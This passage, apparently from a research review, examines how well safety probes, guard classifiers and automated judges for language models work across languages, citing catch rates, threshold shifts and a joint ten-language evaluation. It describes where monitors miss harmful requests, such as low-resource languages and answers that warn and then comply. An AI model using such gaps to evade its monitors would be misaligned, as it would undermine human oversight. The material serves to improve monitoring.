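The probe catches 37 per cent of harmful messages in each of the other two languages, but a new threshold helps only in the second. The company can tell which problem it has from the false-alarm rate, which it can measure using only ordinary messages. It can therefore correct a shift like the one in the second language without any harmful examples in that language.

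To set its threshold in a second language, a monitor needs a fair number of harmless messages in that language. With 1,000 of them, it would set the threshold so that ten scored above it, and the true false-alarm rate would then probably be between 0.5 and 1.7 per cent. Harmful messages also have to be removed from the sample. If one message in a hundred is harmful and nobody removes these, the threshold ends up at about 1.67 instead of 1.33, and the probe catches 63 per cent of harmful messages instead of 75 per cent.

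Setting a new threshold for each language corrects only errors that affect all requests in that language equally. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) applies a method from educational testing to 61 model configurations in ten languages. The method separates a model's general ability to respond safely, the difficulty of each language, and gaps that affect particular prompts in particular languages. The study is about models' own behaviour, but a probe could have the same kind of gaps. For example, it might score requests about fraud normally in Yoruba but score requests about poisons too low, so no single Yoruba threshold would suit both.

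A misplaced threshold does the most damage in languages where the model also refuses less often. Suppose a model complies with 2 per cent of harmful requests in English and 40 per cent in the second language, and that its compliance is independent of whether the probe fires. With the probe missing 25 per cent of harmful requests in English and 63 per cent in the second language, the model answers 0.5 per cent of harmful requests without an alarm in English ($0.02\times0.25$) and about 25 per cent in the second language ($0.40\times0.63$), or about 50 times the English rate.

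### Probes on mixed-language requests

*Latent Safety Probes* tested probes in four models on messages that mixed English with one of nine other languages, including Hindi, Swahili and Yoruba, and on a set in English alone, with 100 requests per language. Probes trained on English had an average AUROC of 0.503, no better than guessing. After they were retrained on examples in all ten languages, their average was 0.497.

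Mixing languages is probably not the main reason the probes failed, so this result is weaker evidence against a shared direction for harm than it looks. The probes did no better on the English set, where they scored between 0.42 and 0.58, while probes that detect harmful requests scored about 0.98 in another of the paper's tests. The labels came from a guard model called Llama-Guard, so the low scores might reflect differences from its labels rather than a failure to detect harm.

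The samples are also too small to compare languages. With 100 requests, half of them labelled harmful, a probe that was only guessing would score between about 0.39 and 0.61 in 95 per cent of tests. Three of the 80 scores for individual models and languages fall outside this range, and chance alone would put about four there. Retraining with a larger set of examples again produced an average change close to zero (−0.005), but three of the four models changed in the opposite direction from before. The experiment does show that adding languages to the training data does not always improve a probe.

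The researchers also compared three ways of testing whether a model uses what a probe reads. The first pushes the activations along the probe's direction. The second trains a direction for swapping activations between prompts, much as Boguraev and colleagues did for grammar. The third, attribution patching, uses the model's gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an activation. The first two methods agreed to some extent about which prompts an intervention affects most, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.80 in the four models. Attribution patching agreed with neither (correlations from −0.20 to 0.05).

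The paper gives these correlations for each model but not for each language, and other researchers might not choose its threshold of 0.6 for every pair of methods. Still, the disagreement between methods matters when testing whether a model uses one harm direction in both English and Yoruba. If researchers test English with one method and Yoruba with another, a difference in the results may come from the methods.

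### Guards that cover many languages

Developers of guards have covered the most languages. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained guards on 1.91 million examples in 17 languages. About three quarters of the examples are machine translations from WildGuardMix, and the rest come from real conversations. The Qwen team's Qwen3Guard supports 119 languages and dialects. Nearly half of its 1.19 million training examples are in Chinese or English, and the team used machine translation to add 15 more languages.

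The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* compares several guards on RTP-LX, a multilingual collection of prompts, many of them toxic. It uses the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of flagged prompts that are harmful) and recall (the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags):

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}$$

The table gives this score as a percentage. Qwen3Guard labels each prompt safe, unsafe or "controversial". Its strict mode counts controversial prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe.

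| Guard | English | Japanese | Arabic | Indonesian | Average of 30 other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard-8B | 95.4 | 53.4 | 21.1 | 34.9 | 35.7 |
| WildGuard-7B | 93.9 | 53.1 | 17.3 | 41.5 | 37.5 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen-7B | 91.2 | 90.2 | 84.9 | 74.6 | 78.6 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, strict | 92.1 | 91.3 | 88.4 | 75.3 | 83.9 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B, loose | 74.8 | 53.9 | 43.5 | 54.9 | 43.9 |

A company that chose its guard by the English scores would pick NemoGuard, which does very badly in Arabic. Multilingual training clearly helps, although it doesn't explain every difference. Qwen3Guard had more training data in Indonesian than in Japanese or Arabic, yet Indonesian is its lowest-scoring language of the ten the report lists separately. PolyGuard, which had no Indonesian training data, scored almost the same, so the Indonesian test prompts may be harder or less consistently labeled.

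The threshold problem also appears in a finished product, Qwen3Guard. Switching it from strict to loose lowers its score by 17 points in English and 45 in Arabic. The guard apparently puts many more toxic prompts in its middle category in Arabic than in English, so a setting that seems tolerable in English can be much too lenient in Arabic.

The average for the other 30 languages could hide very poor scores in a few of them. Even counting these 30, the test covers only about a third as many languages as Qwen3Guard supports.

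The differences between languages almost disappear when Qwen3Guard-8B judges answers instead of prompts. In strict mode, it scored between 76.6 and 78.4 in all nine languages listed. This is encouraging, but the test and much of the guard's training data were translated, which can make languages look more alike than they are.

How much a guard's score drops outside English also depends on the test. PolyGuard's main version scored 94 in English and 86 in other languages on one benchmark, but 72 and 35 on another. It caught 84 per cent of toxic texts in a Portuguese collection, 65 per cent in a Ukrainian one and 46 per cent in a Thai one, although its training data included Thai and not Ukrainian. These collections contain different kinds of text, so the gap isn't due to language alone, but it shows that listing a language as supported doesn't guarantee good performance in it. On requests that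 mix languages, PolyGuard scored 89, compared with 94 on English versions. Kumar and colleagues say they couldn't extend their method to low-resource languages because no model is good enough in those languages to produce the training data.

Weak guards can also distort what researchers believe about models. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) describes a test that gave Llama-3.1-8B 75 harmful requests in each of six languages and used a small version of Llama-Guard to judge the answers. Llama-Guard flagged no answers as unsafe in English and between five and eight in each of Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. But it supports only eight languages, according to *PL-Guard* (2025), a paper on safety in Polish. Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog are not among them, so the true numbers in those languages could be noticeably higher or lower.

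### A joint test in ten languages

The best check on an automated judge is to compare it with people who speak the language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes a joint exercise that did this in 2025, run by government institutes and offices from Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Kenya, South Korea and the UK. They translated more than 6,000 prompts and tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in ten languages. A third language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and human annotators then judged the answers.

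| Language | Answers on which the model and the human annotators disagreed |
|---|---|
| Japanese | 18.9% |
| Telugu | 15.0% |
| Mandarin | 10.6% |
| Farsi | 8.9% |
| French | 8.3% |
| Korean | 6.7% |
| Cantonese, English, Malay, Swahili | 5% or less each |

The judge's errors don't follow the amount of text available in each language. It did worse in Japanese than in Swahili, even though Japanese has far more text. This may partly be because the test wasn't the same in every language. Outside English, most disagreements involved prompts that try to override a model's instructions, and the Cantonese set had no such prompts.

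Disagreement most often arose when an answer began with a warning and then gave harmful information anyway. The judge often accepted such answers, so its mistakes tended to make the models look safer than they were. Annotators also found that answers in French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi tended to avoid a direct refusal because it would seem impolite. A monitor that looks for phrases like "I can't help with that" would miss many of these indirect refusals.

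According to the human judgments, the models' own safeguards were usually a little weaker outside English, but within about 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. But both models protected privacy less well in English than in some other languages. In Swahili, the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points on the same type of harm, so a result for one model in a given language may not hold for another model.

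Vij and colleagues call the findings indicative because most languages had a single test run and few annotators. The annotators' judgments also depended on jurisdiction as well as language. The Cantonese prompts used the dialect of Hong Kong, but the annotators applied Canadian law. One prompt was meant to test whether a model would help infringe the copyright of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, but that copyright had expired in Canada in 2016.

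The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by large AI companies, draws on this exercise in *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026). (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.) The report says nobody yet knows whether safety failures outside English come from the models, the classifiers around them or both, and it recommends testing the two separately. It also asks developers to report results by language, and by dialect or script where that matters, instead of as a single score, and to check automated judges in each language before relying on them. Laboratories could apply this advice in their system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models, by giving each monitor's catch rate and false-alarm rate for every language they support.

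### Covering users without a universal feature

A company could protect its users without a universal feature by training a separate detector for each language, which would work even if the model represented harm differently in each one. This would be feasible for some languages with little data, since Aziz and colleagues' classifier needed only a few Amharic examples to flag most harmful requests. The main difficulty is finding qualified people. The Frontier Model Forum points out that a test of dangerous biological knowledge in a given language needs experts who know both the biology and the language. Testing detectors in 54 languages would also take about 37,500 harmful requests, at the 695 per language calculated earlier.

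Separate detectors also require identifying the language of each message. This is difficult when a message is very short or mixes languages, and the wrong detector may then miss the harm. The detectors could also differ in what they classify as harmful. When Kumar and colleagues had three people label each text as harmful or safe, agreement was only moderate (0.46 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), even for English texts.

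Translating every message into English lets a company use the monitor it already trusts, and this is a strong option for widely spoken languages. When Kumar and colleagues checked 16 languages, people gave nearly the same judgments of whether a text was harmful for the English original and its translation (agreement of 0.94). But those texts were translated from English, whereas a monitor needs translations into English. The company also has to pay for each translation and wait for it. If it uses a probe, it has to run the model again on the translation. The probe then shows how the model represents the translation, which may differ from how it represents the original.

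Translation can fail without warning. One translation model Kumar and colleagues tried does not officially support Hindi. It produced Hindi text anyway, and an automated judge rated 1,691 of its 1,725 translations as bad. Another model had only 69 bad translations in Hindi but did much worse than the first in Chinese. A translator therefore needs to be tested in each language, just as a monitor does, and it is likely to be weakest in the languages where the company most needs help.

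The company could also refuse requests in languages where it hasn't validated a monitor, or send them to a human reviewer. Refusing takes few resources and prevents most unmonitored harm, but if Yoruba is one of those languages, it also blocks every harmless question in Yoruba, which is a false-alarm rate of 100 per cent. The company could instead restrict only dangerous subjects, such as cyberattacks, but it would then need to recognise those subjects in a language where it has no reliable monitor. With any of these policies, the company will sometimes misidentify a message's language and pass it to a monitor that hasn't been tested on that language.

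Combining monitoring methods helps less when they miss the same requests. If a probe misses 63 per cent of harmful requests and a guard misses 30 per cent, together they would miss only 19 per cent if their mistakes were unrelated. In a low-resource language, the combined rate is probably higher, because both rely on models trained on little text in that language and so probably miss many of the same requests.

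With a universal feature, one probe could cover every language without translating messages, identifying their language, or needing harmful examples from most languages. The company could adjust the threshold for each language using ordinary messages. But if the feature is less universal than the company believes, the probe may fail in many languages at once, and the company won't be able to tell from its output.

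If a company has labelled examples in a language, it can measure how well a probe works there, and it matters little whether the feature behind the probe is universal. Universality would be most valuable in languages with no labelled data, where the company can't train a separate detector and translation is least reliable. But nobody can check the probe directly in those languages, so the company's confidence in it has to come entirely from evidence in other languages.
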